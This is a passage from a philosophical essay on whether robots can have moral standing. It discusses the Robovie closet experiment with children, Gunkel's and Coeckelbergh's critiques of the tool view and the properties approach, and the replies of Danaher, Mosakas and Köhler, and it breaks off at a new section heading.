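The experiment in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) comes closest to separating reaction, belief and moral judgement. The researchers had found earlier measures of moral standing too crude. In one previous study, 76% of children appeared to grant moral standing to the robot dog AIBO, compared with 86% for a live dog. The AIBO figure was partly based on children saying it was not OK to destroy AIBO or throw it in the garbage, but as Kahn and colleagues pointed out, a child might say the same about an expensive computer. By contrast, only 12% of more than 3,000 postings on AIBO forums affirmed the robot's moral standing, although a majority of members credited it with mental states.

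According to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, the idea for the new experiment came when Rachel Severson, one of the researchers, was watching a film with colleagues and a scene with a closet made them wonder whether a robot was more like a thing or a person. In 2007 they introduced 90 children in Seattle to Robovie, a humanoid robot from a Japanese laboratory. The children were aged 9, 12 and 15, with 30 in each age group, and each spent 15 minutes with the robot. Robovie shook hands, talked about coral, asked for a hug (94% of the children gave one) and played a guessing game.

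A second experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn at guessing and told it to go into the closet. Robovie protested that this was not fair. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie answered that it did matter and that the remark hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, Robovie said it was scared of the closet because it was dark inside. Hardly any of the children spoke up, though 58% looked at the first experimenter, who then interviewed each child for 50 minutes.

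The shares below are of children who clearly gave the answer shown.

| Answer in the interview | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
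| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17% | 12% | 3% | 11% |

Most children believed that Robovie had feelings and could be a friend, and a narrow majority objected to putting Robovie in the closet. By comparison, 98% said it would not be all right to put a person in the closet, and all the children said it would be fine to put a broom there, so Robovie fell about halfway between the two. Asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and the rest would not choose. One child described Robovie as "half living, half not".

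Children might object to the closet for reasons that aren't moral, so Kahn and colleagues applied a stricter test. A child had to say that the act was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and that it was wrong because it was unfair or harmful. Only 31% of the children met all three conditions for Robovie, compared with 74% for a person. This 31% is perhaps the best laboratory evidence in this literature that some people think a robot can be wronged, because the test excludes children who merely felt uneasy or thought that adults had broken a local rule. The 88% who found the interruption unfair are weaker evidence, because the interviewer read Robovie's complaint back to the children and asked whether they agreed, which may have made it easier to say yes.

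Few children thought that people could not own or sell Robovie. The remaining 86% and 89%, respectively, included undecided and conditional answers as well as clear acceptance, but Kahn and colleagues concluded that the majority regarded Robovie as something people could buy and sell. This is compatible with the children's concern for its treatment, since people buy and sell dogs and still think that a dog can be wronged. More children supported even a right to vote than freedom from ownership. 33% would have let Robovie vote in American presidential elections, and 42% thought it should be paid for teaching.

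The answers changed when the interviewer told a version of the story without humans, in which aliens arrive on an Earth inhabited only by robots like Robovie. In this version, 63% of the children said that it would be wrong for the aliens to sell Robovie, and 79% said that it would be wrong to crush it for recycling. Kahn and colleagues designed the story to find out whether children thought that such robots had moral standing independent of humans. It may also have prompted the children to side with the robots because it resembles stories about a conquered people, in which children know to side with the victims.

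Children who believed Robovie had a mind usually showed moral concern for it too, but not always. Kahn and colleagues grouped the children by their answers to all the questions. Twenty-nine children rated Robovie highly as a thinking, social and moral being, and 25 gave it moderate to low ratings on everything. Another 28 were convinced that it had a mind and was sociable, but only partly supported its moral standing. The remaining eight strongly supported its moral standing while doubting that it had much of a mind. Eight children are too few to support a general conclusion, but their answers show that moral concern for a robot does not always depend on believing it has a mind.

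Kahn and colleagues thought it unlikely that the children were playing along, as an audience does with characters in a play, because most kept to their answers through a long interview in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them. They also cited an experiment in which Severson asked younger children directly whether they had to pretend that Pleo could feel someone touching it. Those who ascribed social and moral qualities to Pleo were not pretending, although children were pretending about a stuffed dog.

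The children's beliefs were sincere but partly false. An operator was controlling Robovie over a wireless network, which let it do things no robot of the time could do by itself, and 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that a person at a computer was behind it. It is impossible to tell how many would have objected to the closet if they had known. The 15-year-olds were more sceptical than the younger children about Robovie's mind and moral standing, but the study included no adults, so it is unclear whether this scepticism would have grown with age.

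Kahn and colleagues did not endorse the view of the children who thought Robovie had been wronged. They wrote that robots do not have human qualities such as moral standing, and arguably never can, so they saw a problem with building robots that claim to have them, as they had done with Robovie. But they were also uneasy about robots that let children order them around, because children might learn to treat other people the same way.

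## The charge that the tool view begs the question

Kahn and colleagues wrote that robots do not have moral standing, although 31% of the children they interviewed gave moral reasons against putting Robovie in the closet. Gunkel asks what justifies this certainty. In his papers and lectures, he makes three arguments against the tool view: that its defenders assume what they have to prove, that they apply the word "tool" to machines it does not fit, and that people do not experience social robots as tools. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

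Gunkel's claims are stronger in some works than in others. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines* (2013), he argued that people can no longer legitimately exclude robots from moral consideration. In *Mind the gap* (2017), he examined how autonomous technology, machine learning and social robots cause trouble for the tool view, but said he wanted to diagnose the trouble and was not condemning instrumentalism as such.

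### Argument 1: The tool view assumes its conclusion

A defender of the tool view can argue as follows:

1. Robots are technology.
2. All technology is only a means to human ends.
3. Something that is only a means to human ends has no moral standing of its own.
4. So robots have no moral standing of their own.

The conclusion follows from the premises. But the word "all" in the second premise covers robots, so anyone who thinks robots might have moral standing has no reason to accept it. Aristotle called a slave a living tool. Anyone who accepted that description could have used the same argument to conclude that nobody can wrong a slave, but the argument gives no reason to accept the description.

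In *The Rights of Machines*, Gunkel wrote that people find robot rights unthinkable because machines are "assumed to be nothing more than instruments of human activity". He writes similarly in *Mind the gap* that the instrumental theory works "by making the assumption" that every technology is a tool, whatever its design or sophistication. The charge of circularity is a sharper version of his point.

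David Levy wrote in 2005 that many people find the notion of robots having rights "unthinkable". Gunkel (2019), in *The Other Question*, separated two meanings of the word. An idea can be unthinkable because people's existing concepts rule it out, as the concept of a tool rules out a tool with rights. It can also be unthinkable because people refuse to think about it, considering it a waste of time. His examples of refusal include the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who called machine consciousness and rights "fairy tale stuff", and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who found such speculation "distracting and irresponsible" given more pressing problems.

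Only the first meaning involves circularity. Sharkey wanted a debate about the safety of the millions of domestic robots he expected, and someone can share his priorities without taking a view on whether robots can be wronged. But those priorities do depend on it being unlikely that robots can be wronged, because if people could wrong a domestic robot, the arrival of millions of them would make the question urgent.

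An argument can apply a general rule to a new case without being circular. A doctor may warn that a new opioid will be addictive because older opioids are, and she gathered her evidence about the older drugs without assuming anything about the new one. The tool view has some evidence of this sort. Gunkel himself says that people have successfully applied it to corkscrews, toothbrushes, garden hoses, smartphones and drones. He also quotes the writer J. Storrs Hall's observation that people have never considered themselves to have moral duties to their machines. If people have never had such duties, they may not have any to the next machine either.

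How far this evidence extends to robots depends on why nobody can wrong a corkscrew. The obvious explanation is that a corkscrew has no feelings and nothing can go well or badly for it. A defender of the tool view who gives this explanation avoids circular reasoning, because we can ask whether a robot has feelings without first deciding whether it has moral standing. But on this explanation the corkscrew lacks moral standing because it has no feelings, and calling it a tool adds nothing to the argument.

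A defender of the tool view who wants to exclude every possible robot, including one with feelings, needs a different explanation, and human origin is the most likely candidate. Johnson stressed that computer systems will always be products of human behaviour and decisions, and Bryson has pointed out that robots exist only because people deliberately made them. Both were writing about responsibility, but someone might use the same reasoning to try to show that nobody can wrong a robot.

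Being made by humans does not by itself make something a mere tool. If a laboratory assembled a piglet cell by cell, and it squealed and struggled like any other piglet, few people would think its origin made it acceptable to kick it. Being made for a purpose does not settle the matter either. Farmers bred sheepdogs for herding, and some parents have had children partly to have help on the farm, but a child conceived by accident has the same standing as one whose parents planned for years. A defender of the tool view may reply that piglets, dogs and children are alive and can feel. That is true, but it makes life or feeling the relevant difference, rather than origin or purpose.

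Philosophers who deny machines moral standing do not usually do so because of their origin either. Gunkel's *Vindication* describes what Steve Torrance calls the organic view of ethical status, which grants standing to sentient organisms, including synthetic ones, and denies it to "mere machines". Gunkel also quotes Peter Singer's remark that the biological facts marking the boundary of our species "do not have moral significance". One could say much the same of facts about who or what produced a being. But Singer replaced species membership with the capacity to suffer, so his argument does not support granting standing to a robot that cannot suffer.

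Gunkel also mentions corporations, which people created and the law treats as persons. They show that things people make can have legal rights. But legislators gave corporations those rights largely because it was useful to people, and few would say that someone who defrauds a company wrongs the company itself as well as its shareholders, staff and customers.

Ownership is no better as a justification for the tool view. The philosopher John Danaher, who discussed Gunkel's argument on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), called the appeal to ownership weak because property rights are not part of the natural order. Legislators decide what people can own, and they need to know what has moral standing to decide well.

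One can also defend the tool view as a policy, as Bryson does, by arguing that people will be better off if they build robots only as tools and treat them accordingly. This argument is not circular, because its premises concern the effects on people. Its conclusion is also different, since someone could support the policy and still think that people could wrong a robot built in violation of it.

The charge of circularity therefore succeeds only against people who treat "it's technology" as settling the matter without giving a further reason. Even then, it does not show that robots have moral standing, because a circular argument can have a true conclusion. Gunkel's *Vindication* argues that the usual criteria for standing fail, which he says makes the exclusion of machines "questionable and morally suspect". But if that failure were enough reason to include machines, it would be enough to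 include corkscrews as well. Gunkel accepts that lawn mowers and corkscrews will remain tools, so he needs some way to distinguish robots from them.

### Argument 2: Not every machine is a tool

One way to tell tools from machines is by what they do, an old distinction that Gunkel draws on in *Mind the gap*. Hegel, lecturing at Jena between 1805 and 1807, defined a machine as a self-sufficient tool. Heidegger mentioned this definition only in a parenthesis about a jet airliner, but Marx thought the difference important and complained that experts in mechanics regard machines as complicated tools. On his account, a running machine uses its own tools to perform the operations that a worker used to perform. A power loom, for example, throws the shuttle that a hand weaver used to throw, and so replaces the weaver.

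Gunkel's modern example is the self-driving car. The vehicle is still the same kind of instrument as before, but its self-driving system replaces the driver. In February 2016, the American road safety regulator told Google that, for the car Google had described, it would interpret "driver" as the self-driving system and not any of the people inside. Gunkel concludes that the tool view has limits, because engineers intend such machines to take a person's place.

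Gunkel also argues that the tool view no longer settles who should answer for what machine learning systems do. After AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol, one of its creators was quoted as saying that they had "no idea what moves it will come up with". Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up bigotry from Twitter users, which its programmers had not intended.

Tools and machines do differ, but the difference weakens the tool view less than Gunkel suggests. "Tool" can mean an implement that a worker handles or, more broadly, anything that serves human ends. The tool view relies on the broader sense, and a power loom fits it because the loom serves the factory owner's ends, even though it is not a tool in the narrower sense. Marx would have agreed, since in the same chapter of *Capital* he called the machine a means for producing surplus value.

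More importantly, replacing a worker is a matter of agency (what something does), while moral standing is a matter of patiency (whether it can be wronged). An employer can cheat a weaver of her wages, but it does not follow that anybody can cheat the loom that takes over her weaving. The regulator's letter to Google doesn't establish moral standing either. The regulator was interpreting the word "driver" in the safety rules, and described the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

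A draft submitted to the European Parliament in 2016 proposed treating sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" with "specific rights and obligations". But as Gunkel describes it, the proposal was meant to deal with unemployment, tax and legal liability, all of which concern people. It did not pass in its original form.

A robot that was a moral agent might also be a moral patient, because if people can rightly blame someone, they can presumably also wrong that person by blaming them unfairly. Gunkel does not make this argument, because he says it would be "going too far" to call AlphaGo or Tay a moral agent. AlphaGo's programmers and human observers had to explain the significance of its moves.

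The distinction slightly weakens the inference from corkscrews to robots, since the two differ in ways that matter for some purposes. But a machine can work by itself and surprise its makers even if nothing we did to it would be wrong.

### Argument 3: People do not experience social robots as tools

Gunkel's remaining argument is about patiency, and his main example is the home robot Jibo. In a July 2014 promotional video, the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal showed viewers a car, a house and a toothbrush, and called them "your things". The camera then zoomed in on a family photograph, and she said that these were the things that matter. She placed Jibo, whom she called "this guy", "somewhere in between".

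Gunkel connects the video with the philosopher Jacques Derrida's distinction between "who" and "what". The toothbrush is a "what", and on the tool view nobody owes it anything. The people in the photograph are each a "who", and others have duties to them. Breazeal had put Jibo between the two, a position Gunkel compares with the family dog's. He then cites research on how people respond to computers and robots, including the media equation and the experiments on Pleo and robot hands, as evidence that the ambiguity extends beyond advertising.

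He says that social robots like Jibo are not, at least at this moment in history, considered either moral agents or moral patients, and he leaves robots with a moral status equal to that of human beings to science fiction. In his view, the problem is that such robots are "neither instruments nor moral subjects", which complicates how people decide what has moral status. This is a much weaker claim than that someone could wrong Jibo. Read strictly, it even implies that nobody can wrong Jibo, if only moral subjects can be wronged.

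The video is poor evidence even for the weaker claim. Its purpose was to raise money through advance orders, so it shows how a company hoped customers would see its product. People already keep many things between the toothbrush and the photograph, such as a grandmother's piano or a wedding ring, that matter far more to them than a toothbrush but have no standing of their own. The comparison with a dog raises a further problem. A dog may owe its place in the household to the family's affection, but someone who kicks a stray wrongs the stray as well, so a place in a family doesn't explain why dogs can be wronged.

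The experiments are stronger evidence than the advertisement, but how much they challenge the tool view depends on which claim its defenders are making. People often present the view as a description of common opinion, as Feenberg did when he introduced it. If it means that everybody regards all technology as mere equipment, then the children who defended Robovie are counterexamples. But its defenders also mean that technology *has* no moral standing, whatever anyone feels about it. People's responses count against that claim only if they are evidence of what robots are owed.

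Some of the reported responses do not even count against describing robots as tools. According to Danaher, Gunkel argues that soldiers do not experience their bomb-disposal robots as mere tools. Yet all of Carpenter's interviewees, even those who had named their robots, defined a robot as a tool, a machine or a mechanical system.

### Are the responses mistakes?

Defenders of the tool view usually explain these responses as anthropomorphism. On this view, people attribute feelings to a robot because it has eyes and a plaintive voice, much as they see faces in clouds. Darling, who takes the responses seriously, also thinks they come mainly from a tendency to project emotions and motives onto machines. The explanation is plausible, but defenders often treat it as proof that the responses are mistaken. Whether this begs the question again depends on what they think the mistake is.

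A person can be mistaken about what a robot is like. Most of the children who met Robovie rejected the suggestion that somebody was operating it from a computer, although somebody was. The researchers could establish that error without taking a position on moral standing. Similarly, someone who believes that a toy dinosaur is in agony is wrong if nothing in the toy could produce a feeling. If people's only reason for thinking that a robot can be wronged is their belief that it is suffering, correcting that belief removes the reason.

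Other people may have no such belief, like the few children who defended Robovie without crediting it with much of a mind. Telling them that Robovie feels nothing would not correct them, because their judgement did not rely on its feelings. A defender of the tool view could still call that judgement an error by arguing that only things with minds can be wronged, but this argument relies on a premise that the relational authors reject.

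A better use of the explanation does not require calling anyone mistaken. Designers give social robots the cues that people respond to in one another. If a robot's cries would upset listeners whether or not it had moral standing, then their distress is not evidence either way about its standing. Similarly, if a smoke alarm goes off at seven every morning, the seven o'clock alarm is not evidence of fire, even on a morning when there is one. This argument denies that people's responses are evidence that robots have moral standing, without assuming that robots lack it.

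Relational critics can reply that the comparison with an alarm is unfair. An alarm is supposed to track whether there is a fire, but they deny that moral standing is a hidden fact for people's responses to track. If standing arises in how people encounter a robot, the encounter does not have to track anything further. They would still have to defend that account of standing independently. If they assume it in order to count people's responses as evidence, and then offer that evidence in support of it, they are also arguing in a circle.

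### "Can" and "should"

Gunkel organises the wider debate around his distinction between whether robots *can* have rights and whether they *should*. The four combinations of answers are also chapter titles in his book *Robot Rights*, reviewed in *The Status of Robots in Moral and Legal Systems* (Ginszt, 2019). In his lecture slides, Gunkel names a representative for each combination. For two positive answers, he cites the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expected in 2002 that the morality of AI programs would become a significant issue once they equalled human intelligence. The passage Gunkel quotes is about whether such programs would be moral, and does not mention what people would owe them. Bryson and Darling give mixed answers.

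| Combination | Example | What Gunkel counts in its favour | What he counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots cannot have rights and should not | The tool view | It reserves rights and responsibilities for humans | Studies of how people interact with robots |
| Robots can have rights and should | Goertzel | People can wait and see what robots become capable of | It postpones the decision, and derives "ought" from "is" |
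| Robots can have rights but should not | Bryson | Robots remain instruments, however clever they seem | It rules out robot companions, and creates a class of servants |
| Robots cannot have rights but should | Darling | It works with people's moral intuitions | It makes morality depend on people's feelings |

The scheme's two verbs change meaning from row to row. When Bryson says that robots should not have rights, she largely means that people should not build robots that would qualify for them. That is a separate question from what people would owe such a robot if somebody built one. Similarly, a couple's excellent reasons not to have a child do not reduce what they owe a child they already have.

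"Can" is also ambiguous. If robots strictly could not have rights, it would be pointless to say that they should, so Darling's position makes sense only if "cannot" means something weaker. Gunkel usually takes it to mean that robots lack the capacities that would qualify them for rights. On the standard legal analysis, which Danaher discusses, a right can consist of a claim, which means that others have a duty not to interfere. Legislators could give a robot a claim against damage to its body and let an authorised person consent on its behalf. They might do this for the sake of people attached to the robot, in which case it would have a legal right but no moral standing.

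Danaher also doubts that anyone can answer the "can" question first. To know whether robots can have rights, he argues, we must already know what justifies giving rights to anything, and that is a moral question. If the capacity to suffer justifies them, we can then ask whether anyone could build a robot that suffers.

Gunkel complains that people in the second row derive "ought" from "is". Hume, writing in 1740, asked that "a reason should be given" for that step, but he did not say that facts are irrelevant to morality. "This robot suffers" does not by itself entail that people should spare it, but it does when combined with "people should spare anything that suffers". Someone who states both premises has committed no fallacy. Gunkel can still reject the moral premise, but he then needs an objection to the premise itself.

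Hume's request that writers explain how an "ought" follows from an "is" creates difficulties for both sides of the dispute over robots. A defender of the tool view may start from the fact that people design robots, own them and use them for their own purposes. To conclude that people owe robots nothing, the defender must also assume that whatever people make for their own use has no moral standing. Piglets bred for laboratory use are a counterexample. Hall's observation that people have never thought they had duties to machines does not justify the conclusion either, because people have overlooked duties before.

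A relational author may begin from the fact that people comfort robots, mourn them and hesitate to switch them off. This does not imply that people owe robots anything, and no further experiment of the same kind could establish that they do. If every child in Seattle had objected to the robot being put in the closet, this would have shown more about children without showing that anyone owed the robot anything. The argument needs a premise like "people owe moral consideration to whatever they respond to as an other". That premise would have to account for difficult cases, such as the people in Bartneck and Hu's experiment who giggled while they hammered a robot to pieces, or a lonely person whom nobody responds to.

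Gunkel knows that this applies to his own side. Danaher reports that Gunkel raises it against Darling, and also asks whose experience should count when people experience the same robot differently. The objection limits his own use of the same studies, so he can cite them to show that many people do not regard social robots as mere tools, as his slides do in arguing against the tool view, but he cannot infer from them that the tool view is wrong about what people owe to robots.

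His solution is to reverse the order of the two questions. Following Levinas, he holds that people are "obligated to respond" to others before they know what those others are, so the "ought" comes first and does not have to be derived from an "is". Danaher suspects that the phrase has two meanings. It may mean that events force people to respond before they have time to think, which is true but has no moral weight. Or it may mean that people have a moral duty to respond, which is a more interesting claim, but the pressure of events does not establish it.

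## The case against judging robots by their properties

A person who rejects the tool view could still think that nobody owes robots anything unless they become conscious. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think this is a mistake, although they agree that the robots of their day feel nothing. Köhler (2023) points out in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* that one of their main reasons is to avoid hard questions about which things have minds.

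Relational critics object that people disagree about which property matters, struggle to define it and cannot prove that a robot has it. These objections are about knowledge, and all of them could be true even if feelings were what gives a being moral standing. Other objections are about what moral standing is. If those succeed, people who examine a robot's properties to decide its moral standing are looking for the wrong thing.

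### Thresholds and marginal cases

Coeckelbergh's first objection is practical. Existing robots fail the tests of consciousness and sentience, so he thought those tests didn't help people decide how to treat robots. He compared robots with trees, which are neither conscious nor sentient, though people may have other reasons to give trees some consideration.

The tests do give an answer, however, which is that nobody owes these robots anything directly. If everyone in a town tests negative for a disease, the test is too strict only if some of them have it. Similarly, the threshold for moral standing is too high only if some robot below it has moral standing, which is the point in dispute. Coeckelbergh thinks some robots do because he has the intuition that those taking part in social life deserve a degree of consideration. People who lack this intuition have no reason to lower the threshold.

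Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed the less demanding criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, which many machines could meet. Coeckelbergh doubted that these capture what is new about social robots, namely their social role and how they appear to people. He also pointed out that newborn babies are not very interactive or autonomous, yet most people give them a high moral status.

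Babies are also a problem for more demanding criteria. If only rational beings have moral standing, then newborns and some people with advanced dementia have none. Animal ethicists call this the argument from marginal cases. It tests a proposed criterion against beings whose standing hardly anyone doubts, so unlike a worry about detection, it bears directly on what standing is.

Coeckelbergh directs the argument at properties that people regard as *sufficient* for moral standing, but it works only against the claim that a property such as rationality is *necessary*.

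The objection that a required property would exclude some humans is also much weaker against sentience than against rationality. Babies and people with dementia feel pain. Coeckelbergh asks whether moral status disappears during sleep, but a sleeper still has the capacity to feel and will use it on waking. The harder cases are people who have permanently lost consciousness, and the dead. Kęstutis Mosakas, a Lithuanian philosopher who defends the properties approach, suggests that abusing a corpse may be wrong because of what it reveals about the abuser's character, without violating a duty to the corpse. Anyone who believes that a permanently unconscious patient can still be wronged needs a basis for moral status other than sentience. That basis might be membership of the human species, which would not give robots moral status.

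In *Rights for Intelligent Robots?* (2024), Mosakas argues that consciousness is necessary but not sufficient for moral standing. He agrees with John Basl, who imagined a machine that experiences colours but has no preference among them. Changing the colour it sees, or switching it off, would not wrong it, because nothing it experiences is good or bad for it.

### Which property, and what the words mean

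Philosophers have proposed several properties as the basis of moral standing. Singer chose sentience. Tom Regan, another defender of animals, argued for being the "subject of a life", with wants, memories and expectations of one's own. David Levy proposed consciousness as the criterion for robots. Coeckelbergh asked how anyone could establish which property is the right one.

One of them could still be right despite this disagreement. The disagreement also does not favour the relational approach, because people can disagree just as much about which relationships matter. If a girl loves the family robot and her brother enjoys kicking it, someone has to decide whose relationship with it counts.

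The prominent views also share an assumption, which Köhler calls "Orthodoxy", that a thing has moral standing only if it, or the kind of thing it is, can have mental states. Mosakas argues that both sentience and more sophisticated mental capacities depend on consciousness. A robot with no mental life would therefore lack moral standing on any of these views, and people would not have to choose between Singer and Regan to reach that conclusion. The choice would become urgent with a robot that had some mental capacities but not others, such as one that could plan and remember its past but could not feel pain.

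Gunkel adds that people disagree about what the key words mean. Some writers use "consciousness" for being awake, others for awareness of oneself, and others for having experiences at all. For "pain", he draws on a 1978 essay in which Daniel Dennett imagined trying to build a robot that feels it. Dennett concluded that nobody could, because the ordinary idea of pain is too confused to give engineers a coherent description of what to build. People assume that pain is unpleasant, for instance, yet some patients on morphine report that they are still in pain but no longer mind it.

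If Dennett was right that our concept of pain is confused, the problem applies to people as well as robots. Dentists still use anaesthetic, and nobody suggests they should wait for a better definition of pain.

Mosakas answers the worry about definitions with an analogy from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. People can learn the word "pink" by being shown enough pink things, without having to ask whether pink things must be less than six miles wide. They can learn what "consciousness" means in the same way, from examples such as a toothache or the smell of coffee.

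People learn the word "conscious" from examples of creatures like us, so someone could learn it and still have no idea how to apply it to a machine. In *The moral ambiguity of the AI consciousness debate*, Wasserziehr (2025) accepts that consciousness intuitively seems enough for moral status, but argues that the word is ambiguous, particularly when people apply it to things that are not alive. Two people who agree that conscious beings matter may therefore mean different things when they ask whether a robot is conscious.

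### Other minds

A woman with toothache feels it herself, but she has to infer her neighbour's from what he says and does. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel both use this difficulty, known as the problem of other minds, against the properties approach. They argue that if people cannot prove that another being has feelings, feelings are a poor basis for deciding how to treat it.

But doubt about whether a being has a property does not show that the property is irrelevant. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors doubted that they could feel pain. That doubt was worth resolving because a baby's pain would matter a great deal, and doctors changed their practice as the evidence improved.

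Judging whether a being is conscious does not require proof. Mosakas objects to doubts that assume only the being itself can tell whether it is conscious. By that standard, people would also have to doubt one another's feelings. In practice, they rely on evidence. A dog that has hurt its paw yelps and limps, has a nervous system much like ours, and shares ancestors with us. The evidence for a robot is weaker, because its insides are unlike ours and its designers may have copied its yelp from a dog.

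Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, accepts the problem of other minds and draws a different lesson from it. He calls his position ethical behaviourism, and his argument has three steps:

1. If a robot behaves roughly like a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, they should grant the robot the same status.
2. Robots can behave in this way.
3. So it can be right to grant robots significant moral status.

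Danaher defends the first step, which is the controversial one, by arguing that behaviour is, for practical purposes, the only evidence anyone has about another being's mind. Even neuroscientists learn which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in scanners what they feel. He applies the same reasoning to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that look and act like humans but have no experiences. He argues that if nobody could tell a zombie from a person, people ought to treat it as a person, because they cannot have a duty to make a distinction they are unable to make.

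Danaher allows that sentience could be what gives a being moral standing. He claims only that the right behaviour is sufficient evidence of sentience, not that the behaviour itself gives a being standing. His position shows that one can take the problem of other minds as seriously as Gunkel does and still hold that standing depends on a property.

The test is also harder to pass than it sounds, because the resemblance has to be consistent. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him sprinting down the street, you have reason to think he was pretending. Robovie's brief, remote-controlled protest about the closet falls far short of this standard. Danaher did not claim that any existing robot had moral status, but he thought the required level of performance might be quite low and that robots might soon reach it, if they had not already.

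The most serious difficulty comes from the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, whom Danaher quotes. Hauskeller argues that a robot's behaviour gives us no good reason to believe that it expresses anything if we can explain the behaviour by its programming. Danaher replies that parents may soon be able to design their babies through genetic engineering, that such babies would deserve the same status as any others, and that evolution is itself a kind of design process. But Hauskeller's point is about evidence, and this reply only answers the claim that designed beings cannot have moral standing. A designed baby cries because it is in pain, whereas a toy may cry only because a manufacturer installed a recording. Danaher could reply that he counts a system's internal operations as behaviour, so discovering the recording would be behavioural evidence against the toy. That is reasonable, but it means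 that people have to look inside the robot after all.

Köhler presses this point with two thought experiments. The first assumes that a human life contains only finitely many distinguishable inputs and outputs, so one could list them all for a particular person and store the list on a chip that controls a lookalike. This "Blockhead twin" would react to everything as the person would, but only by looking up the response. Köhler thinks that if a boulder were about to crush them both and you could save only one, you should clearly save the human. Danaher can agree, because nothing in the chip works like a brain.

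In the second case, everyone on Earth gets a phone and a list of instructions for playing the part of a single neuron, though Köhler admits there are not enough people for this. Together they run a program that copies a human brain and controls a robot body, so this "Global Brain" matches a human both in behaviour and in how its parts work together. Köhler expects that people who think it has no mind would shut it down to save a human, while people who came to believe it had a mind like ours would face a dilemma. He argues that in both thought experiments, judgements about moral standing follow judgements about minds, so Danaher's test is plausible only if everything that passes it has a mind.

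Köhler makes the same argument against the relational authors. People who interact with Robovie may at first feel that it deserves moral consideration, but he expects them to change their minds when they learn that it is a remote-controlled puppet. This is plausible, but Kahn and colleagues did not test it. A few of the children in their study defended Robovie although they did not think it had much of a mind, so judgements about minds and moral standing do not always go together, even if they usually do, as Köhler says.

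### Acting without certainty

In his 2025 case for AI welfare, Sebo also treats the problem of other minds as a reason for care, arguing that a high enough probability of sentience can be sufficient for moral consideration. People already reason this way about other risks. A hunter who hears rustling in a bush should not shoot if there is a fair chance that it is a hiker, and it still matters whether a hiker is there even though the hunter is uncertain.

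Suppose there is a 1% chance that a certain model of robot suffers whenever its owner shuts it in a cupboard. One could give this possible suffering a hundredth of the weight of certain suffering. The weight would be small for a single robot, but if a company had sold a million of them, together they would count as much as 10,000 robots that certainly suffer. That figure is an average, however, and robots of the same model would probably all suffer or all feel nothing, so there would be a 99% chance of no harm and a 1% chance of a million victims.

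It is unclear where the one-in-a-hundred figure comes from. If it rests only on the general point that nobody can prove what another thing feels, it applies to corkscrews too. Müller accepts that uncertainty about the moral standing of others is a real problem, but denies that it gives us a reason to grant robots rights now. Mosakas quotes his remark that the question of machine agency and patiency "may not even present itself now", but thinks it prudent to work on the question in advance because laws and moral attitudes tend to lag behind technology. Müller could agree with Sebo that a high enough probability of sentience matters and still think that the probability for today's robots is too low.

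Gunkel also argues that engineers might have to make a robot suffer to prove that it can. A team that set out to build a robot capable of pain, and succeeded, would have answered the question by causing the harm that people were worried about.

Researchers can sometimes study pain in animals without causing it. In one well-known experiment, chickens that were already lame chose more of the feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens did, which suggested that lameness hurts. This may be harder with robots, because there are none already in pain to study. Researchers could look for signs of pleasure instead, or examine a robot's design before switching it on, but they have not agreed on what to look for.

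This is a good reason for caution in building such robots, but it fails as an objection to the properties approach because it relies on that approach. The experiment would be troubling only because people could wrong a robot by making it suffer, which assumes that the capacity to suffer bears on moral standing.

### Relations and the order of discovery

Coeckelbergh's remaining objection is about what standing is. He argues that philosophers who examine beings one at a time overlook the relations between them and the societies they belong to. He says, for example, that before asking what kind of animal a pig is, we should study how people relate to pigs in industrial meat production and compare this with how they relate to their pets.

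Many people find the comparison between pigs and dogs disturbing, largely because they think a pig can suffer as much as a dog. Without that similarity, the comparison would show only that people treat the two animals differently. Mosakas similarly argues that how people ought to treat animals does not follow from the fact that they keep some as pets and hunt others for fun.

Someone who bases moral standing on properties can also accept that relationships matter. A father owes his own daughter more than he owes the girl next door, but he could wrong either of them. Mary Anne Warren defended a mixed view in 1997, on which moral status depends on both relational and non-relational properties, although she applied it only to living things. Coeckelbergh objected that one cannot simply add relations to a list of criteria, because the two approaches rest on different views of society. In his view,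 it hardly makes sense to say that a thing has properties apart from its relations. But he admitted that it was not yet clear whether attending to relations meant abandoning existing moral theories or only revising them. As long as that is unclear, the importance of relations is not a reason to disregard what a robot can feel.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh go further, claiming that people first decide who matters and then "find" the qualifying properties. There is some historical support for this. Many defenders of slavery claimed that enslaved people were less capable of reason, which served the interests of those who profited from slavery.

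The claim was also false, and opponents of slavery could say so. Their reply would make little sense if the properties people find in one another were only products of earlier decisions. Also, showing how someone came to hold a belief does not show that it is wrong. A man may believe his dog has feelings only because he loves it, but his belief is still true.

Sometimes the evidence about a property comes before any relationship. In 2021, the British government extended its animal welfare bill to octopuses, crabs and lobsters after a review of the scientific evidence that they are sentient, although most people in Britain had never had a relationship with such an animal.

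## The claim that moral standing arises in relations

Criticizing the properties approach leaves open how robots should be treated. In 2010, Coeckelbergh sketched a "social-relational" case for giving some robots a degree of moral consideration. He has revised it several times since, and an objection to one version may not apply to another.

### The first version

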